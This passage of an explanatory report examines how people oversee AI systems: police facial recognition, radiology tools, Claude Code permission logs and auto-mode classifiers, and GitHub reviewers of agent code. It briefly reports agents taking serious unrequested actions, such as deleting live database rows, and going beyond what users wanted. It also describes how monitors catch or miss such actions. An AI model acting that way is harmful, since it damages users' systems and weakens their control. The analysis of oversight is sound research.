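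Officers now encounter roughly one false alert for every 96 arrests. That makes it reasonable to trust the system but hard to stay watchful for its errors, as with other automation that seldom fails. But the arrest total doesn't measure the number of correct alerts. In the first Romford trial, six of the eight arrests did not come from a match by the van's cameras. Three of those six followed stops of people who had avoided the cameras.

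On judicial review, the court upheld the force's policy and found its safeguards clear and effective. This finding concerns work-as-prescribed. Officers in the 2018 and 2019 trials also had a clear instruction to check each match.

The force has also tried cameras fixed to lampposts and buildings instead of vans. It used them in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026 and made 173 arrests in 24 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes plans to install such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, with staff monitoring them remotely. Remote reviewers cannot chase people themselves, which may keep the judgment separate from the pursuit, but they depend entirely on communications, which failed repeatedly in Soho.

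Other reviewers may have almost nothing to judge. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial that led to one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied overseers who could take a second look. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. They took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and carried out 33 interviews. The radiologists were also training junior doctors, so they often explained their reasoning aloud without a researcher having to ask.

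Each department had its own AI tool. In chest imaging, the tool marked possible lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, on CT scans. In breast imaging, it marked suspicious areas on mammograms. In children's imaging, it estimated the maturity of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result, much as the Douglas County teams did with their risk score. They made the diagnosis themselves and used the AI as a second opinion, so they were not purely overseers, but they still had to decide what to do when the AI was wrong. None of the tools gave reasons for its results, and in all three departments the result usually differed from the radiologist's opinion.

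The chest radiologists investigated these differences by enlarging the marked area, moving through the images on either side of it, adjusting the contrast and looking at earlier scans. One radiologist found three marks in places he had not flagged. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another recognised two marks as normal bone. The chest radiologists regularly changed their diagnosis after such an examination, and when they rejected the AI's result they were more confident in their own. One set a scan aside when the tool was out of order, hoping to finish the diagnosis with its help.

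The breast radiologists mostly dismissed the AI's marks after a brief look. They each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on a case. The tool often marked scars and harmless calcium deposits that they had already considered, and one radiologist said, "It’s not worth my time to evaluate it". They were also not reassured when the tool left a worrying area unmarked, and one explained that they could not cancel a biopsy on that basis.

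Bone age was easier to diagnose, but the tool's answers were puzzling. It gave results such as 11 years and 8 months, while the radiologists compared the X-ray with textbook pictures for ages one year apart. When they disagreed with the tool, they could only look again at the same X-ray and book. One radiologist put a boy between 8 and 9, saw that the tool put him close to 10, checked again and kept her estimate. Software existed to highlight the parts of the X-ray that had most affected the result, but the hospital had not installed it.

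Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists examine an AI's results if doing so reduces their uncertainty and they have time and other evidence to consult. The chest radiologists worried about missing nodules hidden behind ribs, and their tool helped them look for these. The breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was cancer than to spot it, and a mark on the image did little to help them decide. Attitudes to AI were similar across the departments, so they probably do not explain the difference. But each department had only one tool, so the study cannot separate the effect of the tool's usefulness from the effects of time pressure or image quality.

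The study also cannot show whether the radiologists or the AI was right, because Lebovitz and colleagues did not have long-term outcomes for the patients. The chest radiologists' extra work may or may not have led to better diagnoses. In one breast case, a radiologist called a patient back because of an area the AI had not marked, and a colleague then judged it benign. The AI may have been right from the start, but nobody could confirm this without following the patient's health.

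Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when people do not examine an AI's results, the arrangement is close to automation, even if it is formally cooperation. That claim is too strong for the breast department, where radiologists who ignored the tool wasted its advice but still made their own diagnoses. The risk of rubber-stamping was greater in the children's department, because the software entered the AI's estimate in the report automatically and a hurried radiologist could have left it there. However, the researchers rarely saw the estimate change a radiologist's judgment.

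Having the AI give reasons would not necessarily solve the problem. An explanation can give a clinician something to check, but it can also just make the AI's answer more persuasive.

### Time, evidence and the cost of disagreeing

Whether overseers question an AI seems to depend on more than how much time they have. The police sometimes had seconds to judge a match, and the breast radiologists had less than three minutes for a whole case. The chest radiologists were overworked too, but they made time to question the AI because they expected to learn something.

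The two settings differ more in the evidence available. A control-room officer had two photographs, and the camera image was sometimes blurred. Better evidence, such as an identity card or a fingerprint, became available only after officers had stopped the person, so an unsure officer could settle the question only through the stop that the check was supposed to prevent. A chest radiologist could consult many more images without disturbing the patient. The breast radiologists were in between, since they could resolve a doubt by ordering more tests, but the patient had to go through them.

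The consequences of a mistake also fall on different people. An officer who rejects a correct match may let a dangerous person walk away, while one who accepts a false match loses a few minutes and the passer-by suffers the other consequences. This gives officers a reason to stop people even if they have no particular faith in the software. In the hospital, radiologists could dismiss the AI's result immediately and with no downside for themselves, although they remained responsible for the diagnosis. Disagreeing was so easy in the breast department that the tool had little chance of correcting anyone's mistakes.

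Lebovitz and colleagues wonder whether radiologists would examine the AI's results more closely if they had to explain why they overruled them. But in Allegheny County, having to write explanations discouraged workers from overriding the score. An organisation could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the overseer agreed with the AI, so that overseers could not avoid the paperwork by agreeing.

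### The effect of being watched

People may work differently when they know a researcher is watching, which is often called the Hawthorne effect. If the effect makes people more careful, the breast radiologists' habit of dismissing the AI's marks is credible, because they did it in front of both researchers and trainees. The chest radiologists' thoroughness is less certain, since some of it may have been due to being watched.

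The direction of the effect is harder to predict for the police. An academic in the van and campaigners on the street might have made officers more cautious, in which case they would stop even more people when unobserved. But Fussey and colleagues found that officers widely believed in the technology and saw their main challenge as proving its worth to outsiders. They might have acted on more alerts than usual because they wanted the trial to succeed.

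Long stays help because staff find it difficult to keep up a performance for months with patients waiting. They also let researchers see unplanned events, such as the hospital's technical failures, which showed how radiologists worked without the AI. Fussey watched six one-day trials over about eight months. Officers had less time to get used to an observer, but the gaps between trials let the researchers go back to people with further questions. Researchers who get to know the staff well during a long stay may accept their explanations too readily. A colleague who has never met the staff can help by reading the notes independently.

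Records provide another check, and observation can correct the records. In Romford, officers went looking for a woman the system had matched, could not find her, and then decided that the match was probably wrong. A log of final decisions would show a rejection, but Fussey and Murray counted an attempted stop because they knew the order of events. In South Wales, unreliable operator logbooks caused slight differences between the police's figures and the researchers', and the force later redesigned the logbooks.

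Researchers can measure the effect of the observer by comparing the same overseers' records from days with and without a visit. Suppose breast radiologists kept the AI's marks on screen for an average of 20 seconds while a researcher was in the room, but for six seconds the following month, when no researcher was there. The researcher's field notes would reflect unusually careful work. If the times were similar, the notes would be easier to trust, provided the cases were about equally difficult and the radiologists did not know that anyone would later examine the timings.

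## Records of approvals, overrides and review times

An auditor can compare an overseer's timings on days with and without a visitor only if the software keeps a log. A log covers every case on every working day, including the routine ones that nobody would send a researcher to watch, and it does not depend on anyone's memory. But it records only what happened inside the software.

### What a log contains

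In the fictional benefit office, one line of the log might show that officer 12 opened draft 4417 at 10:41:07, never opened the tax record, and signed the draft unchanged at 10:41:52. An auditor can use thousands of such lines to work out how often each officer approves, rejects or edits drafts, how long drafts stay open, and which records officers consult.

The auditor has to decide what counts as an override. Counting every edit would treat the correction of a misspelt street name as disagreement with the AI, while counting only rejections would miss the disagreement when an officer rewrites the reasons for a refusal. The office can avoid both mistakes by keeping the draft from before and after each edit.

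Settings matter because they determine which decisions reach a person. Suppose officers could set the system to send out every award below a certain amount without their approval. Changing that setting once would remove thousands of later drafts from an officer's queue, and the officer's approval rate would not reveal it.

Logs from coding agents also record interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions of the company's agent, Claude Code, by reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. An auditor who counted every interruption as a caught error would therefore overstate how many errors users caught. The reasons are uncertain because Claude assigned them,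 and privacy constraints prevented staff from reading the conversations to check.

A supplier's logs also don't show what happens inside its customers' own systems. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface appeared to have a person involved in some way, though that person may not have been paying attention. The true share with a person involved may be higher, because customers' staff may review the results later in systems Anthropic cannot see.

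### Approvals and settings in Claude Code

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. If these are shares of all users, as they seem to be, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

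The approval rate leaves out actions that these settings let through. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and a rule or a bypass lets 600 of them go ahead. The user is asked about the other 400 and approves 388. The approval rate is 97%, but the user had a chance to stop only 400 of the 1,000 actions.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing most permission requests with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier decides which actions may go ahead. It takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through reflexively, though it grants that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands. Anthropic's interest in promoting auto mode is no reason to doubt the counts, which come from its own logs, but they could have explanations other than reflexive clicking.

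The gap between plans and commands is an example. Anthropic suggests that users scrutinise plans more closely than commands, and they probably do, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A user may reject a sound plan because it uses an unfamiliar library or because seeing it written down changed their mind about what they wanted. They have fewer reasons to refuse a request to run the tests. The 39% is still useful evidence that many users read plans before answering and have not stopped paying attention to the agent.

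The approval rate seems to have risen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put it at 93% in March 2026, so the share of requests that users refused fell from 7% to 3% over about the next five months. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests, or the newer users may have been doing safer work. Anthropic did not explain in either post how it sampled the requests, so the rise alone is weak evidence that users became less careful.

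The same problem arises at Anthropic, where the average number of times staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better work by the agent is therefore a likely reason for the fall, but a log of interventions alone would not have shown the improvement.

### Agreement rates in public services

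Spain's VioGén system scores the risk of repeat violence in domestic abuse cases. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time, according to People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has cited the audit and says the officers' trust may be warranted, but questions how much independent judgment remains.

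Officers might also disagree with a system but be unable to act on their disagreement. A brief on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) examines the assumptions that operators have the authority to decide and a suitable way to override the system. Where either assumption is false, a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of what operators think.

It is also hard to tell afterwards how often VioGén was wrong. If police protect someone whom the system rated at high risk and no violence follows, the score may have been too high or the protection may have worked.

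In Poland, staff helped produce the result they were supposed to oversee. They interviewed each unemployed person and entered the answers, which the profiling algorithm used to assign one of three profiles. The Berlin research institute HIIG describes questions that sounded open but had a fixed list of answers, such as one with 22 possible obstacles to returning to work. About a third of the unemployed received profile III, which gave them access to very little help.

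GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of staff said the tool for profiling unemployed people was useless in their everyday work. Yet many treated the computer's result as final. Others used it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person expected. Staff may therefore follow a tool they think is useless, so their agreement with it doesn't necessarily show trust.

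An auditor could look for such adjustments in a more detailed log. One sign would be an answer changed after the profile first appeared on the screen. Another would be an unusually large number of people scoring just on the better side of the boundary with profile III. Either might have an innocent explanation, such as a corrected typing error, so the auditor would still have to ask the staff.

Override rates were much higher when police used facial recognition. Officers rejected 38% of the eligible alerts in the London trials, and operators rejected more than nine in ten at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. These systems were wrong far more often than Claude Code, so the higher rates don't mean that the police were far more watchful than Claude Code users.

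### Why an override rate proves little

The override rate depends on three things. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *h* the overseer's detection rate (the share of errors the overseer catches) and *f* the false override rate (the share of correct outputs the overseer wrongly changes or rejects). The overseer correctly overrides a share *e*·*h* of all outputs and wrongly overrides a share (1 − *e*)·*f*, so the override rate *r* is

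*r* = *e*·*h* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

If the overseer never overrides a correct output, *f* is zero and *r* is *e*·*h*. An override rate of 3% could then mean that the AI is wrong 3% of the time and the overseer catches every error, or that the AI is wrong 30% of the time and the overseer catches one error in ten. The table shows these two possibilities and two others, each with 30 overrides in 1,000 outputs.

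| Overseer | AI errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Errors let through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches everything | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses nine errors in ten | 300 | 30 | 0 | 270 |
| Overrides at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 97 |
| Catches half, with some false overrides | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The example of the random overseer shows the risk of setting a target for override rates. If the benefit office told its officers to override at least 3% of drafts, an officer could comply by changing every 33rd draft without reading any of them.

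The formula also helps interpret the Claude Code figures. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 participants, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If users catch the same share in their own work and refuse only dangerous commands, a refusal rate of 3% would mean that 22% of requests are dangerous, which is very hard to believe. If one request in 100 is dangerous, then of the 30 requests users refuse in every 1,000, only one or two would be dangerous and about 28 would be harmless. Users may behave differently on their own projects, but on these assumptions we can learn almost nothing from the refusal rate about how well they catch dangerous commands.

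Not all of those 28 refusals would be mistakes. A user may refuse a harmless command to do the job another way. Before calculating a false override rate, an auditor must decide whether an "error" means a dangerous action, an action that doesn't work, or anything the user did not want.

A good overseer can have a lower override rate than a poor one. In Anthropic's tests, an early version of its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. At those rates, if one action in 100 is dangerous, the classifier would catch most of the dangerous actions while blocking about 1.2% of all actions, which is less than half as often as users override.

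The 17% is uncertain, partly because it is based on only 52 actions. Anthropic also took those actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

### Rechecking what the overseer approved

To tell a good overseer from a poor one with the same override rate, an auditor needs to know how many errors each one missed. The most direct way to find out is to have someone competent check a random sample of the approved outputs in full.

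None of the 970 approved outputs is wrong in the example where the overseer catches every error, but 270 of them (28%) are wrong in the example where the overseer misses nine errors in ten. Checking a small sample of approved outputs would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart. If 28% were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 20 would be less than 1 in 500.

Rare errors take more work to detect. An auditor who rechecks 300 approved outputs and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the error rate among approvals is below 1%. At nine minutes per check, that would take one benefit officer 45 hours.

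If the auditor also rechecks a sample of the overrides, they can estimate all three quantities in the formula. Suppose the office's officers review 12,000 drafts in a month and override 360 of them. The auditor rechecks 100 of the overrides and finds that 80 were justified, which suggests that the officers caught about 288 errors. The auditor then rechecks 300 of the 11,640 approved drafts and finds that 15, or 5%, were wrong, which suggests that the officers missed about 582 errors.

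The AI therefore made about 870 errors, an error rate of just over 7%. The officers caught a third of them and wrongly overrode fewer than 1% of the correct drafts. These estimates are quite uncertain, because finding 15 errors among 300 drafts is consistent with a true rate of roughly 3% to 8%, so the detection rate could be from about 23% to 45%. But even at 45%, the officers missed most of the errors, which nobody could have inferred from the 3% override rate.

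The people who do the rechecking should reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's draft or the officer's decision. Otherwise they may defer to both and miss the same errors. They also need evidence that settles the question, which researchers lacked for the matches that officers rejected in the London police trials.

Another way to estimate the detection rate is to plant known errors among the drafts, which avoids having to search for real ones.

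If the office assigns drafts at random, an auditor can look for signs of poor review in the existing log. Over thousands of drafts, each officer should receive about the same share of bad ones. If one officer overrides 1% and another 6%, at least one of them is missing errors or overriding correct drafts. The auditor can't tell from the log which officer is at fault, or whether both are, but can see whose drafts to recheck. An average for the whole office would hide the difference.

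Anthropic has searched its records for harm that its users had not stopped. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, based on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

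This comparison is more informative than an approval rate because it counts failures. But the sessions were not a random sample, and users who choose auto mode may do different work from those who don't. Some of the harmful actions under manual approval may also have gone ahead under one of the broad rules described above, in which case the fault lay in the user's settings and no person judged the action.

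### How long an item was open

Every log has review times, but they are most useful as a measure of attention when they are very short. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes for a 500-word letter. If draft 4417 is that long, officer 12 could not have read all of it in the 45 seconds before signing, let alone compared it with the tax record. Reporters have used similar reasoning about insurance claims that doctors denied in seconds.

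The cut-off should be the shortest time in which a competent person could do the check. A full check in the benefit office takes nine minutes on average, but a quick officer with a simple file might need only five, so reviews under nine minutes should not all count as failures. For a permission request containing a short, familiar command, two seconds may be enough.

Even a very short review time rules out a check only during the period the log covers. An officer might read ten drafts in the morning and sign them all just before lunch. The auditor should therefore add up the time from every occasion the same person opened the same item, and ask about any totals that still look impossibly short.

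A long review time proves much less, because the officer may have been studying the file, answering the telephone or eating lunch. Averages are particularly misleading. Suppose an officer signs 119 drafts after half a minute each and leaves the last one open for the other five hours of the shift. The average is about three minutes per draft, as the office planned, but the median is half a minute. An auditor should therefore ask for the median and preferably the full list of times.

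Overseers who know that managers track review times can also leave items open on purpose. A log of which documents they opened and when is harder to fake, though opening a document doesn't prove that anyone read it. A missing entry is stronger evidence, because an officer who never opened the tax record did not use it to check the claimant's income, however long the draft was on the screen.

### Time spent checking at Anthropic

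*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same kind of arithmetic to a whole company, estimating how long employees would need to read everything their Claude agents produce. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein lists the results by department in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026). A week's output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

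The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is optimistic for code. An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through less than a tenth of the output, so engineers cannot be reading everything their agents write. They may still read what matters, because agents produce many intermediate messages and discarded attempts that nobody needs to check.

The study also found that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. As with a draft left open in the benefit office, this time includes any review of the agents' work but doesn't show how long the review took. The advisor Mark Neely points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer* (2026) that the clock keeps running when someone goes home for the night.

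Employees appear to be spending more effort managing agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Neely says this rise took place over six months.

However, meta-work is broader than checking. According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), an automated classifier labeled 2,000 one-line chat summaries as meta-work or not. The category included planning and reviewing for other agents and building monitoring dashboards, but also writing reusable instructions for Claude and documenting how people work. The 22% is also a share of sessions, not of employees' time.

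Some of this work reduces how much people check themselves. Hochstein mentions employees who had one agent review another's output, or had an agent sort the requests they received from other agents. An employee who sets up such a reviewer and an employee who reads the code line by line with Claude's help might both add to the 22%, but an engineer who reads the code without opening a Claude session would not.

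## Studies that follow overseers over months

Researchers can look for drift in the public records of GitHub, a website where programmers share code and review proposed changes to it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used these records to track 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI coding agents. These people submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

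### More approvals and fewer comments

Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's record in two and compared the early reviews with the late ones. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and the median delay between an agent's submission and the review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The changes look larger between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience. Approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

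On GitHub, a reviewer can approve a change, request revisions or just comment. About 60% of the earliest reviews were comments only, so an approval rate of 30% does not mean that reviewers turned down the other 70%. Part of the rise in approvals could therefore come from reviewers approving a change after fewer rounds of discussion.

The approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for the rest. A typical reviewer did only 17 reviews, so a change in one person's rate could easily be chance, but the shift across all 400 reviewers is too consistent to be chance.

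### What the controls rule out

To check whether reviewers had become more lenient towards everyone, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes to the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agent-written code 30.7% of the time and human-written code 37.8% of the time. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below the rate for agent-written code.

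General leniency is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, this comparison pools all reviewers, because too few had enough reviews of both kinds for Yu and colleagues to make the comparison within each reviewer. The human-written changes may also have become harder, for example if programmers gave simple jobs to agents and kept the difficult ones.

The agents' changes did not get smaller over the seven months, so having less to read does not explain why reviewers approved more. But size is a rough measure of difficulty, because a one-line change to a tax calculation can be harder to check than a page of help text.

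Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date. Approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly depended on the date, which suggests that the reviewers had changed. If the agents had improved for everyone at the same pace, the date should have mattered more. But a reviewer's count rises as time passes, and 17 reviews are very few for separating the two effects.

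Another check used 108 people who had reviewed work by more than one agent. Their approval rates rose by between 8.7 and 9.8 points for GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Devin, so an improvement in only one agent cannot explain the rise. But all three agents received updates during 2025, so they may all have improved.

### Habit, justified trust or workload

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have stopped looking closely out of habit, after many approvals that caused no trouble. They may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good. Or a growing backlog may have led them to approve changes and move on.

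They think habit is the more likely explanation for the rise in approval rates, mainly because reviewers also wrote fewer comments. In their view, a reviewer who had good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. They also found that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Reviewers often comment because something is wrong, so better code would attract fewer comments even from someone who read every line. Approvals also usually need fewer comments than requests for changes, so we would expect comments to fall as approvals rise, whatever the cause. And someone with good reason to trust an agent can reasonably spend less time checking it.

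The longer delay is consistent with a growing backlog, but most of it may be time before the reviewer opened the change. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between delay and approval, which counts somewhat against workload as the main cause. They did not directly measure how many changes each reviewer had waiting.

The biggest gap is that they had no data on code quality. Suppose an agent gets 40 of every 100 changes wrong, and a reviewer blocks 30 of those and nothing else, so ten faulty changes get through. Later, the reviewer blocks only 24, again all faulty. If the agent now gets 32 wrong, the reviewer is still catching three-quarters of the faults, and only eight get through. If the agent still gets 40 wrong, 16 get through. The approval rate rises by six points in both cases, so it can't show whether the software is becoming safer or more dangerous.

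Records of which approved changes later caused bugs would help, although some faults are never discovered. A better test would be to have programmers recheck a random sample of early and late approvals without knowing their dates. If more of the late ones were faulty, that would be good evidence against justified trust as the explanation. Habit and workload would remain possible explanations, and researchers would need to know how long each reviewer's queue was to tell them apart.

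The right remedy depends on the cause. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, which makes sense if habit is the problem. Overloaded reviewers need fewer changes to review, and reviewers whose trust is justified may not need to do anything differently.

### From approving to interrupting

Overseers can also change the way they supervise. In the Claude Code records that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that users gradually stop supervising. But users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work from when Claude starts until it stops.)

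Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise Claude as they gain experience, from checking each action before it happens to letting Claude work and stepping in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, but experienced users' extra interruptions don't show that they watch more closely. A user who approves every action can correct Claude by refusing a request, but one who has turned the requests off has to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may be replacing refusals. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

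People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. They may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 15 of the 20 and 20 of the 80 stay for 750 sessions, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% to 43%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Anthropic could check for this by tracking only the people who reached 750 sessions, starting from their first session.

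In data from Anthropic's public API, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. That explains the gap, but it also means that people supervise individual actions less when the work is harder to follow.

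Anthropic doubts that the shift from approving to interrupting would happen as quickly in other fields. Programmers can test code before they release it, while in some jobs checking an agent's output takes as much expertise as producing it.

### Eight tutors over one term

Faas and colleagues followed the eight statistics tutors for three months to learn why overseers lose interest, which usage records cannot explain. One researcher silently observed twelve weekly meetings. The tutors filled in four questionnaires and took part in workshops after six and twelve weeks. Nobody on the research team taught the course, which probably made it easier for tutors to complain.

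In the first workshop, six tutors described the oversight task as repetitive, and in the second all eight did. They had to read long chats and often repeated the same feedback. One called the task boring and later compared it to a chore. As the term went on, tutors mentioned the task less and less in their weekly meetings.

The tutors worried most that their work had no effect. Seven said so in the first workshop and all eight in the second. They could manage the workload, but one found the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students. Another found it empowering to give feedback on the assistant's bad behaviour. Tutors expected to mind the repetition less if they could see the assistant improve.

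In week nine, Faas and colleagues made six changes. Tutors could now choose chats by criteria such as length, save chats for later, share them with other tutors, receive comments on their own feedback and send messages to students. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier feedback to rewrite the assistant's instructions, telling it to give shorter explanations and reveal less in its hints.

Tutors most valued choosing their own chats, which made the work more interesting, and sharing chats with one another. All but one felt more competent at the task than before. Tutors could intervene more directly by messaging students, although one tutor used the messages to comment on the assistant's mistakes instead. Tutors liked receiving comments on their feedback but wanted them more often.

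The work was still repetitive, and tutors still could not tell whether their feedback mattered, because the assistant had changed only once. In the questionnaires, all but one tutor rated the task as sociable as before or less so, even though they had praised the sharing feature in the workshop. Faas and colleagues suggest that sharing may have made tutors notice how little contact the task otherwise gave them. The tutors also still lacked a common standard for how the assistant should behave. An interface can show them where they disagree, but someone responsible for the course has to settle those disagreements.

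The tutors had only about three weeks with the new features, during the busiest part of the term. All six changes arrived together, so their separate effects are hard to judge. Bored tutors may well miss more of the assistant's mistakes, but Faas and colleagues did not measure how many the tutors caught.

### A year in radiation oncology

The tutors spent the rest of their time teaching, but AI took over part of the expert work of the cancer specialists studied in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026). Their hospital system in North America had introduced software that drafts radiation treatment plans. A plan has to give the tumour enough radiation while sparing the healthy tissue around it, and clinicians review and adjust each draft.

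The researchers followed the software's first year of routine use at five sites. Forty-two people took part, including oncologists, medical physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who design the plans. The researchers held 52 think-aloud sessions, 24 interviews and five workshops, spread over the year so they could notice changes.

By the hospital's usual measures, planning with the software was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. But one dosimetrist who had normally worked out three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting". He used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now did so less often. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand.

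Most of this evidence is work-as-disclosed. In one workshop, a couple of staff took longer than they used to when making a plan without the AI, but the exercise was small and informal. Many clinicians had also feared from the start that AI would sideline them, which may have made them quicker to notice signs of decline. Making fewer alternative plans is not necessarily worse if the first plan is good.

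Staff had not stopped checking altogether. An experienced oncologist ignored the AI's plan in a case with unusual anatomy. Another said that in one month the team had caught 23 dose-limit violations that the AI had missed. That is a substantial number, but nobody knows how many violations both the AI and the team missed.

During the study, staff worried about relying on the AI too much, so the researchers added a display showing who had changed earlier plans and why. Clinicians said that seeing colleagues overrule the AI made them less inclined to accept its suggestions. This is encouraging, but the study cannot show how practice would have developed without the display.

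Some staff came up with their own remedies. One planned at least one case a week without the AI. Another started a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

A more direct way to look for lost skill is to test people without AI before and after they have worked with it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the screen.

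Four Polish centres introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy in late 2021 but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies (results summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

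A six-point fall would matter to patients, but the AI may not have caused it. Zhou notes that the patients differed between the two periods and the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The fall in the average number of adenomas per examination was not statistically significant. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits.

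According to The Hospitalist, the fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre with three unusually good months will tend to do worse in the next three.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the result but argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination, such as making sure they see the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them. In a reply printed alongside the letter, Budzyń and colleagues said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than to provide definitive conclusions.

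A Norwegian trial then found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after it. The less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this rise almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

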